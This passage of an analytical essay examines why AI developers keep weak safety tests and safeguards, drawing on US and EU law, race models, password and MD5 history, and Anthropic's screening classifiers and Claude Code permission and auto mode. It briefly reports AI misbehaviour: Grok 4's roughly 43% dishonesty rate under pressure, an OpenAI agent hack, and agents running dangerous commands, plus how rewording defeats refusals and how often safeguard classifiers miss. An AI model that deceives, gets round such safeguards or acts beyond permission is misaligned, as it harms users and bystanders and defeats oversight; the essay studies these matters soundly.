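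The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For the smallest company required to publish a framework, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. An earlier version of the act would have required developers to reach a loosely defined level of safety, by barring them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version omits this duty.

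The European Union's AI Act goes further than either state. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale accidents and misuse. The act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A *Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it must write a framework, state in advance what level of risk they will accept, give the framework to the Commission's AI Office, and follow it. They have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only if that would help reduce the risks.

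Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The act gives developers a reason to sign, because signatories can rely on the code to show that they are meeting their legal duties. Other developers have to persuade the Commission in some other way.

| Law | Publish a framework | Follow it | Reach a given level of safety | Status in December 2026 |
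|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | Yes | No | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes | Yes | No | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | A summary, where useful | Yes, for signatories | A general duty to reduce risks; signatories propose their own limits | In force |

### Whether a duty to keep promises rewards easy ones

Suppose the law requires a developer to follow its own framework, and the developer expects its safeguards to block 95% of dangerous requests. It will break the law if the framework promises 99% but comply if it promises 90%, though the public gets the same safeguards either way. The duty therefore gives the developer a reason to promise 90%, or just "appropriate safeguards". The developer could also comply by improving the safeguards to 99%, but that costs more than lowering the promise.

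The framework that xAI published in August 2025 set a honesty threshold so lenient that a commercial model was unlikely to fail it. One of the framework's tests, MASK, measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. The framework allowed xAI to release a model if its dishonesty rate was below 50%. Grok 4 passed with a rate of about 43%.

Under another, stricter threshold, xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, such as information about biological weapons. Whether that is low enough depends on how persistent users are. If each new wording of a request had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 wordings would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

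SB 53 can't have caused these thresholds by itself, since Newsom signed it about a month after xAI published them. But the law did make such thresholds legally safer for a company than ambitious ones. One advantage of xAI's numbers is that an outsider can tell whether a model has passed. Most other frameworks word their thresholds too vaguely for that, so a developer can't clearly violate them.

An early dispute over SB 53 arose from vague wording in OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as "High" in hacking ability. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behavior for any such model, and said they were missing. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long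 periods, but conceded that its wording was ambiguous. The allegation doesn't prove a violation. But a court could have settled the dispute by deciding what OpenAI had promised, without deciding whether the model was safe to release.

Other pressures discourage easy promises. Experts compare frameworks in public, and the AI Safety Index gave xAI's framework a D. The EU's AI Office can object to a limit it considers too lax. Some customers may care too, though few read safety frameworks. It is hard to tell how much the laws have changed what developers write. Several developers have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, which fits the theory. But competition could also explain this, and some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without them.

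One benefit of vague rules is that they let a developer drop a test that is no longer informative. A framework or law that names a particular test may force the developer to keep running it. A law written in 2024 might well have required multiple-choice questions about biology, and two years later models were scoring too high for such questions to rule anything out. The card industry's password rule was precise and easy to audit, and companies were still obeying it years after NIST changed its advice. A better framework would specify the required result precisely, such as how long a safeguard must withstand skilled testers, and leave the choice of test open. The developer could then replace a weak test without breaking its promise.

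### The case for checklists and disclosure laws

A checklist can keep an organization from forgetting something simple. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that adopted a short checklist from the World Health Organization. But Urbach and colleagues found no significant drop in deaths after about a hundred hospitals adopted surgical checklists in Ontario, where the government required hospitals to report publicly whether they used them. Both studies were before-and-after comparisons, so other changes could have affected the results. Perhaps the results differed because staff in the eight hospitals used the checklist to catch mistakes, while some in Ontario mainly filled it in.

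The minimum for AI is still low, and some developers don't meet it. Almost all the Chinese models in SemiAnalysis's survey, for example, had no published safety result. A law requiring every large developer to publish a framework and report on its models would at least show which developers had no serious plan. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

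Required documents also create a record that lets a regulator follow a company over time. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that developers in California must update their frameworks every year, send regulators quarterly summaries and report serious incidents. The Belfer Center could not tell what companies had done about most of the serious findings it examined. A regulator with the power to ask would have a better chance of finding out, but the public may not learn the answer. New York exempts the incident reports from its public records law, so customers will still have little information when they choose a developer.

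The last argument is that a government can start with a weak rule and tighten it as it learns more. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as this kind of rule. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, government bodies check the claims, and later laws build on the results. A strict law written too early might entrench practices that turn out not to work. Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

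NIST took nine years to go from dropping its old password advice to forbidding the practice. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's AI safety law, SB 53, has already called a gap in it a mistake. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the hack OpenAI's agents carried out in the summer of 2026. New York's law may have a similar gap, because it counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody is killed or injured.

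## What it costs to replace a test or safeguard

When NIST changed its password advice, organizations that wanted to follow it had to edit settings, rewrite policies and sometimes persuade an auditor. Switching costs like these (*S* in the rule for switching) can keep a control in use long after experts agree that it is weak. AI developers also have to worry about delay, because a competitor may release a model while they are still validating a new test.

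### The long retirement of MD5

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. MD5, which Ronald Rivest published in 1992, became a standard way to check that nobody had altered a file. It also helped secure the web, where companies called certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites by signing the fingerprint of each site's certificate. If an attacker can make two certificates with the same fingerprint, a signature on the harmless one is also valid for the dangerous one.

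The cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a serious flaw in MD5 in 1996 and advised people to move to other functions. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced pairs of files with the same MD5 fingerprint. In 2008 another team collected about 30,000 website certificates and found that about 9,000 still had MD5 signatures, nearly all from one brand, RapidSSL. The team used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that let them impersonate any website, and announced it that December. RapidSSL's owner, VeriSign, stopped using MD5 for new certificates almost at once, a month before it had planned to finish phasing it out.

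The change can't have been very expensive by then, since VeriSign could make it so quickly. VeriSign had little to gain from hurrying, because the victims of a forged certificate would mostly have been visitors to other companies' websites.

Getting rid of the existing certificates was harder. A browser that rejected them would have cut its users off from working websites, and Microsoft waited until 2014 to send Windows users an automatic update that blocked the certificates. By then, the makers of the Flame spyware had used an MD5 collision to pass off their program as a Microsoft update. One of Microsoft's licensing services had still been using MD5.

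In 2024, researchers broke RADIUS, a protocol from the 1990s that many organizations use to control who can log in to their networks. RADIUS still relied on the hash function MD5, twenty years after Wang demonstrated collisions in it. An organization couldn't just remove MD5 from its own server, because the equipment at the other end required it. In cases like this, how hard it is to switch depends on when everyone else switches.

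### Password rules that nobody chose

Alroomi and Li (2023), in *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*, studied the rules websites set for passwords on new accounts. Their program tried to sign up with different passwords and inferred each site's rules from the ones it accepted. In December 2021 it did this for 20,119 sites, over a hundred times as many as any earlier study. The researchers then compared the rules with official guidance from different years.

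| US guidance that the site's rules satisfy | All sites studied | Sites among the 10,000 most popular |
|---|---|---|
| 1985, lowest level | 16.7% | 27.4% |
| 2004, lowest level | 42.1% | 77.9% |
| 2017, recommendations | 30.8% | 34.6% |
| 2017, requirements | 1.8% | 3.9% |

Alroomi and Li take these figures as a sign that old advice still has influence. They may be right, but the older standards were less demanding, and a site can meet one without its owner having heard of it. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know which owners meant to follow a standard.

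Their evidence on software defaults is stronger. The most common minimum password length was five characters, which about 38% of the sites used. The researchers examined 500 of those sites, and 85% ran on Shopify, an online shop platform whose default minimum was five. About 12% of all sites accepted a password of one character. In a sample of these, 19% used WooCommerce, another shop platform, which set no minimum by default.

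Somebody opening an online shop probably never thinks about password length. Shopify set a default minimum, and each new shop inherits it. The rule for switching assumes that an organization compares the costs and benefits of a change, but the shop's owner may not know there is a choice to make. Alroomi and Li calculate that if Shopify raised its default to the recommended eight characters, up to a third of all the sites they studied could meet that recommendation. Changing the default once would also take far less effort than having thousands of shop owners each change their own settings.

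A new rule still wouldn't change the passwords customers have already chosen, and forcing them all to pick new ones annoys them. Other improvements need new code. Only about 12% of sites blocked passwords known from earlier leaks, and the researchers suspect this is partly because popular web software doesn't fully support such checks.

Developers probably also keep existing tests by default. A team preparing a safety report can rerun the previous model's automated tests with little effort, but somebody has to propose and defend dropping one. This might be partly why Anthropic kept running its DNA-design test.

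### What goes into a new AI evaluation

The replacement of SWE-bench is one of the better documented cases. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software, and OpenAI used it as one of several measures of autonomy under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI found that some tasks were close to impossible because the instructions left out something essential or the automatic grader rejected correct solutions. In August 2024, OpenAI and the test's creators released a corrected version, SWE-bench Verified.

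To make the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one. That comes to about 5,100 reviews, or about 2,500 hours of skilled work if each review took half an hour. OpenAI rejected 68% of the tasks, and the final version contains 500.

With the best publicly available software for running it, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the old test and 33% of the new one. Since the same model scored so differently, results from the two tests can't be compared directly, and any threshold tied to the old test would have needed revision. For example, if a company had promised extra safeguards for models that scored above 25%, GPT-4o would have crossed that line only because the test changed.

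In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the new version and recommended that other developers stop too. Models had apparently seen some of the tasks in training, and many of the tasks they still failed turned out to be faulty. A developer deciding whether to pay for a new test has to consider that it may be obsolete in 18 months.

OpenAI at least had a set of tasks to repair. A developer that needs an entirely new test of dangerous abilities has more to do:

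- **Write the tasks.** In biology, this takes specialists who know which steps are hard, and they can't publish their questions without helping both attackers and models in training.
- **Validate them.** Somebody has to show that success on the test has something to do with success in the real world. For a biological design, that may require laboratory work.
- **Find out how well people do.** METR's HCAST, a set of 189 mainly technical tasks, required 563 attempts by skilled people, who spent more than 1,500 hours on them.
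- **Test older models again.** Without their scores, nobody can tell whether the newest model is much more dangerous than the last one.
- **Rewrite any threshold that mentions the old test.** The company must then get the change approved and explain it to regulators and the public.

At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, METR's human attempts would have cost about $150,000. Having three people attempt each of 100 harder, week-long tasks would take 12,000 hours and cost $1.2 million at the same rate. Even that is a small expense for a company that trains leading AI models. Time and experts are harder to get. Hiring more virologists, for example, doesn't make a week-long experiment finish sooner.

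Changing a framework can also take months. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on August 18 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It does not seem to have published a new version by early December. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, so a new threshold might require changes to both.

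A test that every developer reports is even harder to abandon. Customers and journalists use it to compare models, so a company that stops publishing its score looks as if it has something to hide. If people assume a missing score is worse than average, any developer whose score is better than that assumption has a reason to keep publishing. People then expect even lower scores from those who stay silent, and soon only the developers with the worst scores have anything to gain from silence. This happens whether or not the test measures anything useful, as long as people believe it does. OpenAI's recommendation about SWE-bench Verified was a sensible way around the problem, since a company loses much less by dropping a test when its competitors drop it too.

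### Delay and the race to be first

Replacing a test doesn't always delay a release, because a developer can keep using the old test while building the new one. *S* includes delay when the new test takes a long time to run, or when its result may require more work on the model. If competitors will make a model obsolete in six months, a month's delay shortens its useful life by a sixth. A developer that hopes to reach a decisive breakthrough first may value a month much more.

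*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models that second situation. Several firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to finish first, and safety, which makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but slows the work. The firms believe that being first is enormously valuable, and a catastrophe would hurt all of them, whoever caused it.

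If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose more from AGI than it gains. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

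A simpler example, not taken from the paper, shows how this can happen. Two firms compete for a prize worth 10. Whichever wins, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which the prize is destroyed and each firm loses 100. If both race, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −16. A firm that drops out while the other carries on can expect −20, so neither drops out. If both stopped, each would get 0, and neither would want to restart alone, because even a certain winner could expect only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Both firms would therefore stop without being forced to if each believed the other would stop too.

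The paper's model also allows for commitments of this kind. If a firm convincingly promises to go slower and spend more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it makes AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few developers.

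Competition also lowers *d*, the reduction in risk that a firm can expect from switching. Suppose five equally matched firms are racing to build AGI, and one of them adopts a test that would cut the risk from its own AGI by five percentage points. It has a one-in-five chance of winning, so if its odds stay the same, the overall risk falls by only one point. The delay from switching also raises *S*.

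The result about the number of firms depends on the assumptions. In Polborn (2025), an earlier model by one of the same economists, the danger also comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Both models also describe a contest for one prize, whereas in today's market several developers sell leading models at once, and one that releases a month late loses only some of its sales.

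There is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made unsafe choices more likely, as did a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round, which was among the strongest predictors. Players made fewer unsafe choices when the risk to themselves was highest, but in the paper's regressions this difference could have been due to chance. Players in a game have no safety staff, customers or regulators, so the experiment is better evidence about the temptation to choose unsafe development than about what companies do.

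### Testing time and the promises to wait

The best-known evidence of shorter testing concerns OpenAI. The Decoder mentions reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers sometimes got only days to examine new models, compared with months in the past. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 release, and one said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient.

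That is a plausible reason to need less time, and a model that differs little from its predecessor needs less testing than GPT-4 did. But automation can't speed up everything. If an expert took two months to notice a dangerous ability, an automated test would have caught it sooner only if somebody had known to look for it.

Developers' safety frameworks also take competition into account. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

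If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, that condition alone doesn't guarantee much. A developer that blocks 95% of dangerous requests could fall to 60% and still do better than a rival that blocks half. Preventing such a drop would depend mostly on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive quoted by Semafor explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". TIME reported that under the new version of the policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both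 that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". A promise to wait only while ahead makes sense if a company can give up no more than a small lead. But it may rarely apply, because if three developers each think that one of the others could be ahead, none of them has to wait.

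Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its framework, which it has since revised. The company wrote that its measures would protect society only if other developers took similar ones, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did.

These clauses show that the companies are concerned enough about delay to plan for it, but not that a rival's behavior has ever led one of them to weaken a particular test.

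### How much competition explains

If competition is the main cause of weak testing, developers with a comfortable lead should test better than those trying to catch up. Grades in the AI Safety Index roughly fit this prediction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the strongest models and got the best grades for risk assessment, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which are further behind, both failed. But the leaders also have more money and safety researchers, and publish more for the reviewers to grade, which could also explain their better results. Even these three had not run a human uplift trial on a flagship model.

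Comparing one company at different times removes some of those differences. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months when it had a clear lead, and tested some later models for much less time after its rivals had caught up. This is what the theory predicts, but it is only one company, and over the same period OpenAI also released models more often and automated more of its testing.

Competition is a poor explanation for weaknesses that would take almost no time to fix. In a few sentences, Google DeepMind could have stated what test result would have changed its mind about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic could have repeated its warning that LAB-Bench could no longer rule out danger. A company in a hurry should also want to drop a useless test, unless the test takes so little effort to run that nobody bothers to remove it.

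Organizations also keep weak controls when they aren't in a race. An online shop gains no lead over its rivals by accepting five-character passwords, and VeriSign wasn't racing to build a decisive technology. Competition is probably a better explanation for why developers skip slow, expensive tests than for why they keep quick ones that no longer work.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories have seen this pressure firsthand, but they were advocating a policy, and they didn't identify which tests the pressure has cut short.

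### Whether joint commitments have made delay cheaper

Since then, the heads of the companies have said they want to coordinate. OpenAI's Sam Altman called on the industry to put egos and competition aside and suggested that a joint plan might be coming (Oreskovic, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, September 2026). He also accepted that giving more attention to safety would have drawbacks, but thought it was worth it to keep people's confidence in American developers (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

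By then, OpenAI had paused some training on its own. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is right that credible caution leads competitors to slow down, some of them should have done so. It isn't clear that any did, though a pause that a company can end at any time may not be a credible commitment. Anthropic's abandoned pledge will have made such promises harder to believe.

A binding agreement would change the calculation more. On November 30, OpenAI published a proposal for shared standards, *People must remain in control of the future*. Under it, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit or the evidence needed to pass it. Until both are settled, a developer can't know how long its rivals would have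 to wait.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for legislation, including auditing, risk assessments and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Agreement among all the leading developers is likely to be difficult, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

The White House Accord is further along because six companies have accepted the same deadlines for hiring auditors and setting up safety teams. If all six meet them, none loses ground to the others by doing so. But the deadlines announced so far don't specify how long a company must test a model before releasing it, and no Chinese developer is among the six. A company that spends an extra month on testing therefore still bears most of the resulting losses by itself.

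A narrower agreement might be easier to reach. Developers could agree to switch from a saturated test to its replacement on the same date, and they could share the expense of building the new test. They would not have to slow down, and none of them would look evasive for no longer reporting the old score.

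## How inconvenience keeps stronger safeguards out

Sharing the work of building a better test would reduce the one-off effort of switching, but many controls also impose a large ongoing burden (*U* in the rule for switching). They interrupt people and block harmless work, so much of this burden falls on users. Users who find it too great may bypass the control or switch to another provider.

### The price of a minute a day

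Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that ignoring security advice is usually rational, because the effort of following it outweighs the harm the attacks would do. Security specialists often complain that people who ignore their advice are too lazy to follow it.

One of Herley's examples is the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. Herley estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. A worker on the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour earned that in less than three minutes, so advice that took more than three minutes a year wasn't worth following, even if it prevented every attack.

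Checking addresses for a minute a day takes about six hours a year. Herley valued that time at twice the minimum wage, which comes to $15.9 billion across the whole population, or 265 times the losses.

The $60 million leaves out the time victims spend recovering from their losses. Many people were also already taking some care, and losses might have been much higher if nobody had. Still, the result would hold even if the true figure were a hundred times larger. Banks also refunded most victims, which further reduced what users had to gain.

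The same reasoning limits how much time any precaution is worth. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes ten hours of each victim's time, a perfect defense is worth only about one second of each user's time a day.

False alarms add to the inconvenience. Browsers warn users when something is wrong with a website's security certificate, but in 2009 phishing sites rarely used certificates, so they didn't trigger the warnings. Nearly every warning was about a legitimate site with an expired or faulty certificate. Herley found no evidence that these warnings had ever saved anyone from harm.

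Herley's argument works best when each person's possible loss is small. An employee who clicks on the wrong link may lose nothing personally and still let an attacker into the whole company. The company therefore has good reason to want employees to be more careful than their own interests justify.

### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) treated this as a management problem in *The Compliance Budget*. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. Employees weighed the effort of complying against the benefit to themselves and the company, and they had only so much effort to give. The researchers called this limit the *compliance budget* and argued that a company should manage it as carefully as its money.

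Sasse says in *Designing for the Human Element in Security* that the burden of security adds up across tasks, and that the perceived burden matters more than the measured one. A useless control can therefore keep out a useful one. If employees will spend ten minutes a day on security and a pointless password rule takes six, they won't accept a better control that takes five.

Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, described how employees of an energy company worked around security rules that got in their way. Half of those interviewed shared passwords, because a colleague who needed access to a system would otherwise wait too long for permission. 53% had put data they considered sensitive on their own unencrypted USB drives. The company issued encrypted drives, a stronger control, but employees found them slower, and some found them too small for their files.

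Ignorance only partly explains why employees break security rules. In a survey of 1,256 employees, one question asked about a group that had to share restricted files before a deadline, though some members lacked access. The most common answer, chosen by 33%, was to email the files to everyone, even though the people who chose it rated it a serious breach, 4 on a scale of 5. Missing the deadline would certainly cause trouble, while a leak was only possible. Some managers broke the rules in the same ways.

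Safeguards also inconvenience employees in ways that never appear in a security budget. For *The Great Authentication Fatigue*, Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014) asked 23 employees of a US government organization to record every login for a day. The employees averaged 23 logins each, and about one in eleven went wrong. Some refused to have a work laptop because it meant more logins, so colleagues couldn't reach them on business trips. The group was small and made up of volunteers, many of them computer specialists, but people with less training would probably not have found logging in easier.

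The British government drew on this research when it revised its password guidance in 2015, according to University College London's *Human-centred security policy*.

### Strict passwords where users cannot leave

*Where Do Security Policies Come From?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) argues that some websites demanded much stronger passwords than others because their users were less likely to leave over the inconvenience. Customers can easily choose another shop, but few people change jobs over a password rule.

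Researchers compared the password rules at 75 American websites by calculating the strength, in bits, of the simplest password each site would accept. Each extra bit doubles the number of passwords an attacker has to try. A rule requiring six digits gives 19.9 bits, while one requiring eight characters, including capitals, lowercase letters and digits, gives 47.6.

Sites in the study with more users, more value at stake or more frequent attacks did not have stricter password rules. The investment company Fidelity, which managed $1.4 trillion, accepted six-digit passwords. PayPal, which phishers imitated more than any other site in the study, required only about 27 bits of password strength, while USAJobs, the federal government's job site, required more than 52.

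Sites had looser password rules if they sold advertising, paid for search advertisements or had users who could go elsewhere. A shop loses a sale when a customer forgets a password, but a federal tax office doesn't lose taxpayers that way because they have no other office to pay.

The looser rules could be adequate because the sites had other protection, such as limits on guessing. If a site allows three guesses a day, trying every six-digit number on one account takes about 900 years. Longer passwords help mainly when someone steals the site's file of scrambled passwords and can guess without limit. Guarding that file is the site's job, so a site with strict rules was partly making its users compensate for its own possible failure.

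Florêncio and Herley's comparison doesn't prove that captive users were the cause. They point out that universities and government sites may have copied one another or followed official guidelines, in which case recognition value would explain some of the difference.

Mayer, Kirchner and Volkamer (2017), in *A Second Look at Password Composition Policies in the Wild*, repeated the study in January 2016 with 70 of the original sites and 67 German ones. The effect of choice appeared again in both countries, though it was smaller in Germany:

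| Median strength required | Users can go elsewhere | Users cannot |
|---|---|---|
| US sites, 2010 | 19.9 bits | 41.5 bits |
| US sites, 2016 | 26.6 bits | 47.6 bits |
| German sites, 2016 | 26.2 bits | 31.0 bits |

Sites that sold advertising tended to have looser rules only in the United States, and paying for search advertisements no longer made a difference in either country. As in 2010, none of the security reasons explained which sites were strict. Since then, 37 of the 70 American sites had tightened their rules and only 8 had relaxed them. Sites that had suffered a password breach were not significantly more likely to have tightened theirs.

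German banks had the loosest password rules of any group, with a median of 16.6 bits. But they required a one-time code for each transaction, so a thief with only the password would struggle to move money. One bank told the researchers that strict limits on guessing and secure data centers made strong passwords unnecessary.

Customers who could leave pushed companies toward protection that people barely notice. Organizations whose users could not leave had no such pressure to drop rules that did little good. But customers object to useful burdens as well as useless ones, so leaving safeguards to the market could remove both. American banks had to cover most fraud, which gave them a reason to replace any protection they removed. An AI developer loses revenue when a customer leaves over a refused request, so it has the same reason to lighten its safeguards. Most of the harm from misuse falls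 on strangers, though, so the developer has much less reason to replace what it removes.

### What it costs to screen requests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how inconvenient a strong safeguard can be and how much that inconvenience can be reduced. Anthropic trains them on a written list of what is and isn't allowed, and uses them to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

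The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) needed 23.7% more computing than running the model alone. It also led to 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Both increases were smaller than in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had switched to a smaller model for the classifiers.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, write that these costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. They tested three replacements against an updated version of it:

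| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious weaknesses per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

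The first replacement was stronger but used 50% more compute. The researchers then added a small classifier that checked all traffic and passed only about a tenth of it to the larger one. In the final version, they replaced the small classifier with a *probe*, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while it writes its answer. The probe needs almost no extra compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

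If the previous generation still added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the final version adds about 0.8%. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, *U* would fall from $237 million to about $8 million. If that developer expected the classifiers to save it $50 million a year, it would reject the previous generation but accept the final version.

The refusal rate fell much less than the amount of computing. Cunningham and colleagues report a final rate of 0.05%, while their table gives 0.073% for the previous generation. That is 500 refusals per million requests instead of 730. They compare the final rate with the 0.38% from 2025 instead. The version with the small classifier refused only 360 requests per million, so the last reduction in computing slightly increased refusals. All these figures include justified refusals.

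An average refusal rate also doesn't show who gets refused. A virologist working on a vaccine asks about many of the same things as someone building a weapon, and a security tester has to look for ways into a client's network. If one request in 200 came from such specialists and they received all the refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 10% of their requests were refused. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, but the overall rates they report don't show how often working scientists get refused.

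Developers can reduce this inconvenience by passing flagged prompts to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, or by giving vetted customers wider access. Vetting probably works better for established laboratories than for students or independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them.

### Permission prompts that people click through

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can delete files and send data to other computers. By default, it used to ask the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

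Most commands are safe, so even a careful user would approve most of them. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude asked them to approve, so they seem to have focused on the questions that deserved their attention, much as Herley would predict.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful.

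Users could get stronger protection by running Claude Code in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment where a bad command can do little damage. But a sandbox needs new settings for each new thing the agent has to do, and anything that requires access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Many users clicked "approve" instead.

*Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes a compromise that Anthropic introduced in March 2026, in which a classifier reviews the riskier actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with the testers. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

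Anthropic decided how strict to make this safeguard based on inconvenience. A quick first check blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one blocked. Together they block only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but they miss 17% of dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses to cut false alarms to about a twentieth.

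The 17% estimate is rough because it comes from only 52 real cases. The trade-off may still be a good one, since users might well switch the checks off if their agent stopped at every twelfth action. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who actually examines every command, and it still recommends human review for important systems.

### Whether running cost is a reason or an excuse

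A developer can easily blame running cost for not using a stronger safeguard, because outsiders can rarely check the claim. If cost is the real obstacle, the safeguard should become more common soon after its cost falls.

Anthropic offered auto mode to customers on one plan in March and opened it to everyone in July. In August it made the mode the default for individuals and small teams, a week after it stopped charging them for the classifier's computing. Auto mode also saved users time. Business customers who used it submitted about 25% more code changes, though this may partly be because the keenest programmers adopted it first.

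Anthropic did not change the default for large organizations at the same time, because it wanted to give their administrators time to review the change. In an October update, it still described the change as upcoming. The obstacle was the effort of switching, since the mode was no harder to use in a large company than in a small one.

The screening classifiers fit the prediction less well. Anthropic introduced them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when they were still expensive to run, so it accepted the expense once it considered a model dangerous enough. The final, cheap version is used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the time of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic was screening every prompt. The lower cost must have made that easier, but Fable 5 was also more capable, which would have justified more screening even at the old cost.

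Both examples come from one company's account of its own successes. A developer that left a strong, convenient safeguard unused would be unlikely to disclose it, so the public record probably makes inconvenience look more decisive than it is.

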